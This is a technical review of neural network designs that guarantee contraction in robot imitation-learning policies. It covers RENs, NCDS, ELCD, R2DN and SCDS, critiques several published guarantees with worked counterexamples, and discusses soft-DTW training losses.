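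The 2021 text also has an error in the rate here. For a chosen factor $\alpha$, it divides one block by $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha^2$, so the condition guarantees a factor of only $\sqrt{\alpha}$ per step. In one variable, a designer who asks for a factor of 0.25 can get a system that multiplies gaps by 0.49. Shakib's version uses $\alpha^2$. With either this error or the missing term in continuous time, the system still contracts and only the rate is weaker, so a plot of converging trajectories would probably not reveal either error.

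Revay and colleagues also allow a full matrix $D_{11}$, in which neurons can feed each other in loops. The outputs $w$ then have to solve the equation $w = \sigma(D_{11}w + \dots)$. A solution is an equilibrium of a fast process running among the neurons, which gives the network its name. The equation has exactly one solution whenever $W \succ 0$, and the contraction condition ensures this because $W is its lower-right block. Revay and colleagues report that, in their experience, the triangular form often gives similar results, and it does not require solving an equation at every step.

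Every contracting REN has a finite Lipschitz bound $L$, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes, but contraction alone does not determine how large $L$ is. Revay and colleagues give a second direct parameterisation in which the designer chooses $L$ in advance. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) adds a version whose inverse is a network of the same kind and recovers the input from the output.

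### What the networks can represent

The set of contracting RENs is large, so the guarantee for all weights extends beyond simple systems. Revay and colleagues show that the set contains all stable linear systems, all deep feedforward networks and the previously proposed contracting recurrent networks. It also contains chains in which a stable linear system feeds a static nonlinear function, or the reverse.

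Wang and colleagues proved a stronger result for discrete time. A REN with enough states and neurons can match the outputs of any contracting system with a finite Lipschitz bound to within any chosen tolerance, for all inputs up to any chosen size. The proof uses the fact that old inputs gradually lose their effect on a contracting system, so its present output depends almost entirely on a recent stretch of inputs. A REN can store that stretch in its state by shifting each entry along one place per step, and the deep network inside it can then approximate the system's output as a function of the stored inputs.

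This theorem supports using RENs as controllers that respond to measurements. It provides much less support for using them as imitation policies that receive no input and whose motion depends only on the starting state. The proof moves the starting time into the infinite past, so that the starting state no longer matters, and the approximating network discards its own starting state after a fixed number of steps. The motion from the starting state is all that such an imitation policy produces, so the theorem does not show that a REN can reproduce every contracting motion plan.

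If a policy has the form $\dot{x} = f(x)$, its trajectories cannot cross each other or themselves, because the state at the crossing point would need two different velocities. A policy whose state is only the two coordinates of a pen therefore cannot draw a figure of eight. Adding latent states removes this limit, since paths that cross on paper need not cross in a larger space. Martinelli and colleagues added two extra states, initially zero, to the two measured quantities of their pendulum for this reason.

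The other limit is that a REN satisfies the inequality with one constant $P$, and some contracting systems have no such $P$. More latent states may help here too. The invertible output map of Abyaneh and colleagues can also help, because it makes the metric vary in the robot's own coordinates.

For simpler networks, the map can be written down exactly as well. A firing-rate network has the form $\dot{x} = -x + \sigma(Wx + Bu)$, with a single matrix $W$ connecting its neurons. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) proves that $W$ satisfies the corresponding contraction condition at rate $\gamma$ if and only if

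$$W = 2\sqrt{1-\gamma}\;\mathrm{diag}(e^{d})\,S\,V^\top V - \mathrm{diag}(e^{2d})\,(V^\top V)^2$$

for some vector $d$, some invertible matrix $V$ and some matrix $S$ that never lengthens a vector. With one neuron, $S$ is a number between $-1$ and $1$, and the formula reduces to $2\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,S\,a - a^2$ with $a = e^{d}V^2 > 0$. Its largest value is $1 - \gamma$, at $S = 1$ and $a = \sqrt{1-\gamma}$, and it can take any lower value. Those are exactly the weights for which a single neuron contracts at rate $\gamma$.

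## What other designs and training methods produce contracting policies?

RENs rely on a single constant metric to satisfy their matrix inequality, and they run slowly on a graphics processor (GPU) because it has to evaluate their neurons one after another. Several other designs avoid one or both of these limits, but not all of their published guarantees hold as stated.

### Fitting a small model under constraints

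Earlier methods enforced contraction as a constraint while fitting the demonstrations, which only works if the model is simple enough for the optimiser to handle the constraint. Ravichandar, Salehi and Dani (2017) used a Gaussian mixture model, which blends several simple motions with weights that depend on the state. *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics* (Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues, 2024) describes its metric as a matrix of polynomials. Blocher, Saveriano and Lee (2017) also fitted a mixture and added a stabilising correction, which made the motion contract locally. Sindhwani, Tu and Khansari (2018) built the velocity field from kernels, functions that measure how similar two states are. This kept the fitting problem convex, but they imposed the constraint only around the data points, so the field may fail to contract elsewhere.

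If the velocity field is a polynomial, an optimiser can enforce contraction at every state. The condition requires the polynomial

$$-y^\top\left(J(x) + J(x)^\top + 2\gamma I\right)y$$

to be nonnegative for all $x$ and $y$. Any polynomial that is a sum of squares is nonnegative, and a semidefinite program can search for the squares. The trouble is size. For a velocity field of degree five, the unknown matrix in that program is 12 by 12 for a pen moving in the plane, but 252 by 252 for an arm with seven joints. The program also has to be solved together with the fit. A network of tanh neurons is not a polynomial, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

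### Integrating a matrix network

The Jacobian of an ordinary network depends on all its weights at once, which makes it hard to keep negative definite. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues therefore work in the opposite direction. In their Neural Contractive Dynamical System (NCDS), a network $J_\theta$ maps the state to a $D \times D$ matrix, from which they form

$$\hat{J}(x) = -\left(J_\theta(x)^\top J_\theta(x) + \epsilon I\right).$$

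This matrix is symmetric, and all its eigenvalues are $-\epsilon$ or less. The velocity at $x$ comes from integrating it along the straight line from a base point $x_0$:

$$f(x) = v_0 + \int_0^1 \hat{J}\big(x_0 + t(x - x_0)\big)\,(x - x_0)\,dt.$$

The base point can be anywhere, such as the mean of the training data. Training fits the base velocity $v_0$ along with the weights.

The paper claims that $f$ has $\hat{J}$ as its Jacobian for any $\theta$. If so, the policy would contract at rate $\epsilon$ with $K = 1$ for any weights, and unconstrained training would be safe. However, the theorem behind the claim shows only how to recover an existing function from its Jacobian. It doesn't imply that an arbitrary matrix-valued function is the Jacobian of some function.

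In one dimension there is no difficulty, because every continuous function has an antiderivative. In higher dimensions the matrix must also satisfy an integrability condition:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{J}_{ij}}{\partial x_k} = \frac{\partial \hat{J}_{ik}}{\partial x_j} \quad \text{for all } i, j, k.$$

If $\hat{J}$ were the Jacobian of $f$, both sides would be the same second derivative of $f_i$. NCDS does not enforce this equality, and it is unlikely to hold by chance. In eight dimensions, the network can vary 36 entries of a symmetric matrix independently, whereas the entries of a symmetric Jacobian must all be second derivatives of a single scalar function.

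A small example shows what goes wrong. Take

$$\hat{J}(x) = -\begin{pmatrix} 1 + x_2^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues never exceed $-1$, and put the base point at the origin with zero base velocity. The integral gives

$$f(x) = -\begin{pmatrix} x_1 + \tfrac13 x_1 x_2^2 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the state $(3, 3)$, the matrix network outputs $-\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, but the true Jacobian of $f$ is

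$$\begin{pmatrix} -4 & -6 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its symmetric part has eigenvalues of about $0.85$ and $-5.85$, so some gaps between neighbouring trajectories grow there. The policy therefore does not contract in ordinary distance, the only distance covered by the guarantee claimed for NCDS.

This particular policy still reaches the origin from everywhere, and on any bounded region it contracts in some other metric. In general, NCDS doesn't guarantee even that. Keep the base point at the origin, but set the base velocity to $(3.6, 0)$ and let

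$$\hat{J}(x) = -\begin{pmatrix} 1 + 18x_1^2x_2^2 & -3x_1x_2 \\ -3x_1x_2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All eigenvalues of this matrix are below $-0.5$ at every state. The integrated policy is

$$\dot{x}_1 = 3.6 - x_1 + x_1x_2^2 - 3.6\,x_1^3x_2^2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + x_1^2x_2.$$

Its velocity is zero at $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(3.6, 0)$. A contracting policy has exactly one equilibrium, so this policy does not contract in any metric. The equilibria at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are both stable, so two robots that start near different ones settle at different points. A neural network can approximate this matrix as closely as needed on a bounded region. The three equilibria persist under a small approximation error because the Jacobian of $f$ is invertible at each of them.

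What does the construction guarantee, then? The integral is an average of negative definite matrices multiplied by $x - x_0$, so

$$f(x) = v_0 - S(x)\,(x - x_0) \quad \text{with } S(x) \succeq \epsilon I.$$

The second term always pulls the state towards the base point, and every trajectory ends up within about $\|v_0\|/\epsilon$ of it. If $v_0 = 0$, every trajectory converges to the base point at rate $\epsilon$ or faster. Placing the base point at the goal and fixing $v_0$ at zero would therefore restore global stability, though not contraction in ordinary distance.

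### Has anyone noticed?

NCDS takes its integration step from *JacNet* (Lorraine and Hossain, 2019), an earlier method for learning a function through its Jacobian. *JacNet* acknowledges that with more than one input, the learned matrix may not be the Jacobian of any function, in which case the integral depends on the path. The paper leaves this problem to future work, and its experiments use only one input.

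*Extended Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2024) repeats the claim for any $\theta$ and adds that the result does not depend on the path or the base point. It gives no integrability condition and no repair. Jaffe and colleagues, who propose a competing design, also accept $\hat{J}$ as the Jacobian, but they criticise NCDS for its slow integral and its restriction to symmetric Jacobians. *Diffeomorphic Obstacle Avoidance for Contractive Dynamical Systems via Implicit Representations* (2025) also treats NCDS as contractive and builds on it.

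Roboticists know the condition. Hou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Generation of Conservative Dynamical Systems Based on Stiffness Encoding*, state that a contractive field needs a matrix that is both negative definite and exact (their word for integrable). The paper lists NCDS among the methods that produce contractive systems but does not apply the condition to it.

One result in the extended paper is hard to square with the claimed Jacobian. It shows NCDS learning the field $\dot{x} = Ax$ with

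$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetric part of $A$ has an eigenvalue of $+1$, so a policy with a symmetric negative definite Jacobian could not match this field on any open region. If the learned field is as close to this one as it looks in the plot, its Jacobian is probably not the matrix that the network outputs.

A true repair exists for shallow networks. Richter-Powell, Lorraine and Amos (2021), in *Input Convex Gradient Networks*, derive the condition under which integrating a product such as $J_\theta^\top J_\theta$ returns a function with that Jacobian. It holds if $J_\theta$ is the Jacobian of a single layer $\sigma(Wx + b)$. With that choice, the NCDS integral has a closed form,

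$$f(x) = c - \epsilon x - W^\top h(Wx + b),$$

where $c$ is a constant vector and $h$ applies a smooth increasing function to each entry. This policy does contract at rate $\epsilon$ with $K = 1$ for every $W$ and $b$, and it needs no numerical integration. Adding layers breaks the condition. Richter-Powell and colleagues conjectured that suitable deeper networks exist, but according to *Gradient Networks* (2024) nobody had identified one by then.

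Even the true repair seriously restricts the policy. With $K = 1$, the Euclidean distance to the goal has to shrink at every moment, so the policy can't reproduce a demonstration that backs away from the goal before approaching it. The policy also can't spiral into the goal, because its Jacobian is symmetric.

The integral is also slow to compute. The extended paper reports 1.23 milliseconds for one integration step in two dimensions and 40.9 milliseconds in eight. Learning the dynamics in a smaller latent space reduced the eight-dimensional time to 20.2 milliseconds. Approximating the integral can also cause a problem during training, because an optimiser can exploit a fixed set of evaluation points. Richter-Powell and colleagues recommend choosing the points at random.

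The extended paper also replaces the constant $\epsilon$ with a learned vector whose entries only have to exceed $10^{-10}$. At that minimum rate, the gap between two trajectories would take about seven billion units of time to halve, so the guaranteed rate would be too slow to matter in practice even if the Jacobian claim were true.

### Factoring the velocity through the goal

Jaffe and colleagues avoid the integral with a design called Extended Linearized Contracting Dynamics (ELCD). It writes the velocity directly as a matrix times the displacement from the goal $x^*$:

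$$\dot{x} = A(x, x^*)\,(x - x^*), \qquad A = -Q^\top Q + R - R^\top - \gamma I.$$

Here $Q$ and $R$ are neural networks that output square matrices and may depend on the state in any smooth way. The goal $x^*$ is either set by the designer or learned during training. The velocity at $x^*$ is zero by construction, so the equilibrium is at the goal even before training.

The guarantee follows in one line. The term $R - R^\top$ only rotates the displacement, so it cancels from the rate of change of its length:

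$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|x - x^*\|^2 = (x - x^*)^\top A\,(x - x^*) \le -\gamma\,\|x - x^*\|^2.$$

Every trajectory therefore approaches the goal at rate $\gamma$ or faster, without overshoot, for any setting of the weights. This guarantees convergence to the goal but not contraction. Because $A$ changes with $x$, the policy's Jacobian is $A$ plus a term that grows with the distance from the goal.

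The two-variable system that separated stability from contraction at the start,

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 - x_1^2,$$

is an ELCD policy. It has $\gamma = 1$, $Q = 0$ and a rotation term with off-diagonal entries $x_1$ and $-x_1$. As shown earlier, it does not contract over the whole plane. Replacing $x_1$ in the rotation term with $\tanh(x_1)$ changes nothing about the growth of very small sideways gaps, so one ordinary neuron is enough to produce it. The basic ELCD is globally stable for every setting of its weights, but it is not globally contracting with a finite $K$.

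Jaffe and colleagues prove contraction by a different route, and their proof covers bounded regions only. They use the converse theorem for exponentially stable equilibria, which supplies a metric that varies with the state. In its simplest form, the squared length of a small gap $\delta x$ in this metric is

$$\delta x^\top M(x)\,\delta x = \int_0^\infty \|\delta x(\tau)\|^2\,d\tau.$$

This is the gap's total squared size over its whole future. It must decrease, because each passing moment removes some of that future from the total. A designer can train and run the policy without computing the metric, but then doesn't know $K$.

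Davydov (2024), in *Learning Globally Contracting Dynamics from Demonstrations*, gives the result as a bound on two trajectories, with rate $\gamma$ and an overshoot constant that the slides do not specify. On a ball of radius $r$ around the goal, a short calculation supplies one. Suppose the policy's Jacobian differs from its value at the goal by at most $\ell$ times the distance from the goal. Since that distance shrinks as $e^{-\gamma t}$, a small gap grows at a rate of at most $-\gamma + \ell r e^{-\gamma t}$. Integrating over time gives

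$$K \le e^{\ell r/\gamma}.$$

The pairwise rate is $\gamma$ on any such ball, but the bound on $K$ grows exponentially with the size of the workspace. In the two-variable system, the true $K$ grows almost as fast.

The basic ELCD also cannot reproduce a demonstration that moves away from the goal, for the same reason as before. Jaffe and colleagues illustrate this with the extended NCDS paper's linear system, whose matrix $A$ has the off-diagonal entry 4. Multiplying the second coordinate by 4 turns that entry into 1. The symmetric part then has eigenvalues $-0.5$ and $-1.5$, so ELCD can represent the rescaled system for any $\gamma$ below 0.5.

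For nonlinear motions, an invertible network learns the change of coordinates. Jaffe and colleagues train this network together with the dynamics, whereas NCDS trains its coordinate map beforehand. A map trained separately may turn the demonstrations into motions that no ELCD policy can follow. Jaffe and colleagues argue that, with a flexible enough map, the map and dynamics together can represent any contracting system, because a smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium becomes linear in suitable coordinates. This result does not limit how strongly the map stretches distances, so it does not control $K$.

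Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues describe NCDS as the first network that contracts for all parameter values, and Jaffe and colleagues make a similar claim for ELCD's global guarantee. However, contracting RENs date from 2021, before either network, and their guarantee holds globally.

### Replacing the neurons with a whole network

The Robust Recurrent Deep Network (R2DN) keeps the linear system of a REN but changes what it is in feedback with. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, use a deep network $\phi$ that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its outputs never differ by more than its inputs do. In discrete time the model is

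$$\begin{aligned} x_{t+1} &= Ax_t + B_1w_t + B_2u_t + b_x, \\ v_t &= C_1x_t + D_{12}u_t + b_v, \qquad w_t = \phi(v_t), \end{aligned}$$

with a linear output equation as in a REN. The direct connections between neurons, $D_{11}$ in a REN, are gone, and the layers of $\phi$ take over their work. Several known constructions give networks that are 1-Lipschitz for every setting of their weights, so only the linear part needs a new one.

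The difference between two trajectories must decay to zero if the gain around the loop is less than one, which holds when the linear system always shrinks a signal going from $w$ to $v$ and $\phi$ never amplifies it on the way back.

To build such a linear system, take free matrices $X$, $Y$, $F$ and $C_1$, of sizes $2n \times 2n$, $n \times n$, $n \times q$ and $q \times n$, and form

$$H = X^\top X + \epsilon I + \begin{pmatrix} C_1^\top C_1 & 0 \\ 0 & FF^\top \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} H_{11} & H_{21}^\top \\ H_{21} & H_{22} \end{pmatrix}.$$

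Then set

$$E = \tfrac12\left(H_{11} + H_{22} + Y - Y^\top\right), \qquad A = E^{-1}H_{21}, \qquad B_1 = E^{-1}F.$$

The inverse always exists because the symmetric part of $E$ is positive definite. In the metric $P = E^\top H_{22}^{-1}E$, the squared distance $V$ between two different states under the same input then satisfies

$$V_{t+1} < V_t - \|\Delta v_t\|^2 + \|\Delta w_t\|^2,$$

where $\Delta v_t$ and $\Delta w_t$ are the differences between the two trajectories in the input and output of $\phi$. Since $\phi$ is 1-Lipschitz, $\|\Delta w_t\| \le \|\Delta v_t\|$, and the distance falls at every step.

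For one state and one signal, ignoring $\epsilon$, choose

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = C_1 = 1.$$

Then $H$ has 3 on the diagonal and 1 off it, so $E = 3$ and the model without input is

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac13x_t + \tfrac13\phi(x_t).$$

The slope of $\phi$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the slope of the update lies between $0$ and $\tfrac23$. The distance between any two states therefore shrinks by at least a third at each step, for any parameters of $\phi$.

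The published construction guarantees some contraction factor below 1 per step but doesn't let the designer choose it. A designer can set an upper bound on the factor by multiplying $A$ and $B_1$ by a chosen $\rho < 1$. The inequality above then gains a factor of $\rho^2$ on its right side, so each step multiplies the distance by at most $\rho$. In the example, $\rho = 0.75$ lowers the largest slope from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac12$. As with a REN, $K$ still depends on a metric that changes during training.

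The redesign was meant to increase speed. Barbara and colleagues compared R2DNs with RENs of similar size on a desktop GPU. The REN and R2DN columns give the time per step for the first three tasks and per image for the other two.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling aircraft vibration | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4× |
| Estimating a hidden state | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0× |
| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7× |
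| Classifying handwritten digits | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3× |
| Classifying small photographs | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5× |

The RENs in this comparison had the triangular $D_{11}$. Barbara and colleagues note that evaluating it one neuron at a time is efficient on a CPU but not on a GPU, which gains its speed from doing many operations at once. A robot that runs its policy on a CPU may therefore see a much smaller benefit. Even the slowest REN step in the first three tasks took less than a millisecond, fast enough for a control loop that runs a thousand times per second. The gain is probably larger in training, where each update simulates long sequences.

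The R2DNs were about as accurate as the RENs overall, though slightly worse at modelling vibration and classifying photographs, and better at estimating the hidden state. With $k$ neurons in $L$ layers, the nonlinear part of an R2DN has about $k^2/L$ parameters, compared with about $k^2$ in a REN. The network $\phi$ can have any architecture with a 1-Lipschitz version, including convolutional networks for images, which are hard to fit into a REN.

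### Other distances and other structures

The distance doesn't have to come from a matrix $P$. Suppose it is the largest gap in any one coordinate, known as the infinity-norm. For the firing-rate network $\dot{x} = -x + \sigma(Wx + Bu)$, with slopes of $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, contraction at rate $\gamma \le 1$ then requires only that each row of $W$ satisfies

$$W_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i}|W_{ij}| \le 1 - \gamma.$$

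This comes from the non-Euclidean contraction theory of Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2022). A direct parameterisation follows at once. Leave the off-diagonal weights free and set

$$W_{ii} = 1 - \gamma - s_i^2 - \sum_{j \ne i}|W_{ij}|$$

with a free number $s_i$ for each neuron. There is no matrix to invert, and the overshoot constant no longer depends on training. It is 1 in the infinity-norm and at most $\sqrt{n}$ in ordinary distance. If the coordinates are joint angles, no joint's gap can ever exceed the largest initial gap of any joint. The price is that strong connections between neurons force strongly negative weights on the diagonal. For networks of the form $\dot{x} = -x + W\sigma(x) + Bu$, the same condition on columns gives contraction in the 1-norm, which adds up the gaps in all coordinates.

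Large contracting networks can also be assembled from small ones. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2022), in *RNNs of RNNs*, connect recurrent networks that each contract in a metric of their own. Let $M$ be the block-diagonal matrix of those metrics and let

$$L = B - M^{-1}B^\top M$$

be the matrix of linear connections between the networks, where $B$ is free. Then $ML + L^\top M = 0$, so the connections have no effect on the weighted distance, however strong they are. The assembly contracts at the rate of its slowest member. The two directions of feedback between any pair of networks have to balance, however, so a designer can't choose them independently.

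Some tasks need several equilibria or a repeating motion, which contraction rules out. Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2025), in *Lurie Networks with Robust Convergent Dynamics*, give unconstrained parameterisations for a weaker property, $k$-contraction, which requires $k$-dimensional volumes to shrink instead of distances. With $k = 1$ it is ordinary contraction. With $k = 2$, areas shrink but some distances may grow. The system

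$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 - x_1^3, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -2x_2$$

is an example. Its Jacobian has diagonal entries $1 - 3x_1^2$ and $-2$, whose sum is always negative, so every small area shrinks. It has two stable equilibria, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$. Larger $k$ also permits repeating motions. But these policies give up the property that made contraction attractive after a push, because a displaced robot may settle somewhere else.

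### Encouraging contraction with a penalty

A designer can instead keep any architecture and penalise violations of contraction during training. *Environment-Aware Stable Neural Koopman Dynamics Learning for Input-Driven Systems under Environmental Constraints* (2026) adds the average of

$$\max\left(0,\ \lambda_{\max}\left(\tfrac12(J + J^\top)\right) + \beta\right)$$

over the training data to the loss. The term is zero wherever the model contracts at rate $\beta$ or faster in ordinary distance, and positive elsewhere. It works with any differentiable network, which is its main advantage over the constructions above. But it is only one term in the loss, so training may accept some violations in exchange for a better fit. Even a penalty of zero covers only the sampled states. A pushed robot is usually at an out-of-sample state, where the penalty says nothing.

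The training method in *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) encourages contraction in the sampling process that a diffusion policy uses to choose an action. The policy starts from random noise and refines it over many small steps, which amounts to following a differential equation in an artificial time. Contraction makes the final action less sensitive to numerical and learning errors during sampling. The robot's state stays fixed during this process, so contraction there does not guarantee that the robot's motion contracts.

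A one-dimensional example makes the difference clear. Let the robot's velocity equal its action, $\dot{s} = a$, and let the sampler follow

$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = -5(a - s)$$

for one unit of artificial time $\tau$. Two noise samples that start 1 apart produce actions that differ by less than 0.007, so the sampler contracts strongly. It converges to $a \approx s$, however, and the robot then moves away from zero at a speed proportional to its position. Two robots that start 1 cm apart are about 7 cm apart after two seconds. More reliable sampling can still make a robot behave better in practice, but it provides no bound on how two motions converge.

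### Guarantees and costs side by side

| Design | What holds for every setting of the weights | Distance | Adjustable rate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fitting | Nothing; the optimiser must enforce the constraint | Depends on the method | Yes, through the constraint | Small models and a constrained solver |
| NCDS | Trajectories stay bounded; contraction can fail | Ordinary distance, as claimed | No; $\epsilon$ bounds the matrix, not the true Jacobian | An integral for every velocity |
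| ELCD | Convergence to the goal; contraction on bounded regions | Varies with the state, usually unknown | Yes, but $K$ can grow exponentially with the region | Two matrix networks, plus an invertible map for most tasks |
| REN | Contraction everywhere | Constant $P$, learned | Yes | Slow on a GPU |
| R2DN | Contraction everywhere | Constant $P$, learned | Not as published; scaling $A$ and $B_1$ adds it | Needs a 1-Lipschitz network |
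| Row-sum condition | Contraction everywhere | Largest gap in one coordinate | Yes, up to 1 | Restricts strong connections |
| *RNNs of RNNs* | Contraction everywhere | One metric per subnetwork | Through the slowest subnetwork | Feedback must balance |
| Contraction penalty | Nothing | Ordinary distance | A target only | Jacobian eigenvalues during training |

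## How is a contractive imitation policy assembled and trained?

Besides a contracting network, a usable imitation policy needs a map into the network's latent space and a map back out, because the latent state usually has a different number of variables from the robot's state. SCDS (state-only contractive dynamical system), the policy of Abyaneh and colleagues, builds both maps from components whose parameters gradient descent can adjust without constraints. It is called "state-only" because training uses recorded states and no velocities.

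Let $y$ be the robot's state and $z$ the latent state. From a starting state $y_0$, SCDS computes a planned state $\hat{y}(t)$ as follows:

$$z(0) = C^\dagger g^{-1}(y_0), \qquad \dot{z} = f(z), \qquad \hat{y}(t) = g\big(C\,z(t)\big).$$

Here $f$ is a continuous-time REN without an input, $C$ is a matrix, $C^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, and $g$ is a stack of invertible layers.

### What each part does

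The REN makes the policy contractive. Abyaneh and colleagues usually give the REN 32 to 64 latent states, even for a pen whose state is two coordinates. The extra states let a planned path cross itself.

The matrix $C$ reduces the latent state to the dimension of the robot's state. For the pen, $C$ has 2 rows and at least 32 columns. The invertible layers then bend the result into more complicated shapes. A REN with many more neurons can imitate about as well without these layers, but Abyaneh and colleagues found it much slower to train.

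The invertible layers are coupling layers of the kind that Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, designed for generating images. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, $w_1$ and $w_2$. It leaves $w_1$ alone and uses it to rescale and shift $w_2$:

$$y_1 = w_1, \qquad y_2 = w_2\, e^{s(w_1)} + t(w_1).$$

The functions $s$ and $t$ are neural networks. To invert the layer, read $w_1$ off the output, evaluate $s$ and $t$ on it, and undo the shift and the scaling:

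$$w_2 = \big(y_2 - t(y_1)\big)\, e^{-s(y_1)}.$$

This calculation doesn't invert $s$ or $t$, so they can be arbitrary networks. Since one layer changes only half of its input, the next layer swaps the roles of the halves. Jaffe and colleagues note that designers often use random permutations instead.

The pseudoinverse $C^\dagger$ gives the starting latent state $z(0)$. For the rollout to begin at $y_0$, $C z(0)$ must equal $g^{-1}(y_0)$, which exists because $g$ is invertible. If $C$ has more columns than rows and its rows are linearly independent (full row rank), infinitely many values of $z(0)$ satisfy this equation. $C^\dagger$ gives the shortest one, and the rollout begins exactly at $y_0$. Abyaneh and colleagues instead ask for full column rank, which a matrix with 2 rows and 32 columns cannot have. A matrix with more rows than columns can have full column rank, but then $C z(0)$ cannot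 reach every vector, and the rollout generally starts near $y_0$ rather than at it.

The REN in SCDS has no constant offsets, so with an activation such as tanh its equilibrium is $z = 0$. The robot's equilibrium is then $g(0)$, which training has to move to the goal $y^*$. A designer could instead replace $g(w)$ with $g(w) - g(0) + y^*$, which puts the equilibrium at the goal for every parameter setting. This constant shift doesn't change the distance between rollouts.

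### Training on whole rollouts

Each training update has five steps.

1. Pick the starting state of a demonstration and compute $z(0)$.
2. Integrate the REN with a differential equation solver to get $H$ latent states.
3. Pass each of them through $C$ and $g$ to get a rollout.
4. Measure how far the rollout lies from the demonstration.
5. Differentiate this loss back through all the earlier steps, including the solver, and adjust every parameter by gradient descent.

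Most earlier methods skip the solver and fit the policy's velocity to the demonstrator's at each recorded state, which requires measuring that velocity or estimating it from successive positions. Small velocity errors can then add up to a drift along the rollout that the loss does not measure. SCDS compares positions along the rollout, so this drift raises its loss. This difference matters less for a contractive policy. If the policy contracts at rate $\gamma$ with $K = 1$, and its velocity error along the demonstration never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the rollout stays within $\varepsilon/\gamma$ of the demonstration.

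The robot's state in "state-only" can include velocity. Abyaneh and colleagues include it in some experiments, so that the policy plans position and velocity together. The architecture does not force the planned velocity to be the derivative of the planned position.

The horizon $H$ is the number of states in a rollout. A larger $H$ captures finer detail but requires more integration steps, and the gradient calculation has to cover all of them. Each handwriting demonstration contains 1000 points, but the published settings use 20 to 50 states per rollout.

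Large time steps can also break the contraction guarantee. The guarantee holds for every parameter setting, but only for the exact solution of $\dot{z} = f(z)$, which a solver approximates. The simplest solver, Euler's method, replaces the equation with $z_{t+1} = z_t + f(z_t)\,\Delta t$. For $\dot{z} = -50z$ and a step of $0.05$, each step multiplies $z$ by $-1.5$, so the computed rollout diverges even though the exact solution decays rapidly to zero. A REN has a guaranteed minimum contraction rate but no maximum, so training can reach parameters that cause this divergence. Smaller steps or a solver that adjusts its step size to limit the error remove the problem.

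### Comparing motions that run at different speeds

If the rollout and the demonstration have the same number of points, the loss can be the mean squared distance between matching points. However, this loss penalises a robot that follows the right path slightly late, and it cannot compare a trajectory of 50 points with one of 1000.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) handles both cases. It uses a table whose entry $d_{ij}$ is the squared distance between point $i$ of the rollout and point $j$ of the demonstration. An alignment is a path through the table from the first pair of points to the last, where each step advances the rollout, the demonstration or both by one point. The DTW distance is the smallest sum of entries along any alignment. For example, the motions $0, 0, 1, 2$ and $0, 1, 2$ have a DTW distance of zero, because one alignment matches both zeros of the first motion to the single zero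 of the second.

A computer does not need to try every alignment. It fills a second table with the cheapest total up to each pair:

$$r_{ij} = d_{ij} + \min\left(r_{i-1,j-1},\ r_{i-1,j},\ r_{i,j-1}\right).$$

The last entry is the answer. The minimum causes trouble in training because the gradient jumps whenever the best alignment changes. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, replace it with a smooth approximation,

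$$\text{softmin}(a_1, \dots, a_n) = -\beta \log \sum_i e^{-a_i/\beta},$$

which approaches the ordinary minimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. The gradient then averages over all alignments and gives the cheap ones more weight. SCDS uses $\beta = 0.1$.

Abyaneh and colleagues describe soft-DTW as the less computationally demanding of the two measures. But according to Cuturi and Blondel, both take time proportional to the size of the table, and soft-DTW needs more memory because its gradient requires the whole table. The advantage of soft-DTW is that it is differentiable. The short horizon saves time because comparing 50 states with 1000 points requires a table of 50,000 entries instead of a million.

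The smoothing also biases the result. Blondel, Mensch and Vert (2020), in *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series*, proved that, with squared distances, a perfect copy of the demonstration never minimises soft-DTW. The bias is large when neighbouring points are much closer together than $\sqrt{\beta}$, so it depends on the units of the data. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and the demonstration has two points, at 0 and 0.1, the two-point rollout with the lowest loss runs from about 0.025 to 0.075, only half the distance. If the points are at 0 and 1 instead, the error is below one part in ten thousand.

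Blondel and colleagues correct for this by subtracting half the soft-DTW of each motion with itself. In imitation learning, the demonstration's own term is constant, so the correction only requires computing one extra small table, which compares the rollout with itself. For squared distances, they proved that a perfect copy is a stationary point of the corrected loss, which is weaker than proving that it is the minimum. SCDS uses the uncorrected version.

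### More than one demonstration

When a rollout starts at a state between several demonstrated starts, Abyaneh and colleagues weight the loss against each demonstration by the inverse square of the distance between its starting state and the rollout's. If one demonstration starts 1 cm away and another 3 cm away, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. With equal weights, a rollout that copied one demonstration perfectly would still have a positive loss because it differed from the others.

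When a rollout begins exactly at a demonstrated start, the distance weighting gives that demonstration all the weight. The published experiments train only on such starts, so the loss reduces to the average mismatch between each demonstration and its own rollout. The weighting therefore has no effect on the trained policies and matters only for the paper's bound on the loss from starts that were not demonstrated.

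### Practical choices

| Setting | Published values | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| Latent states | 32 to 64 | Fits more complex motions with a larger REN |
| Coupling layers | 4 to 10 | More flexible output, but more possible stretching |
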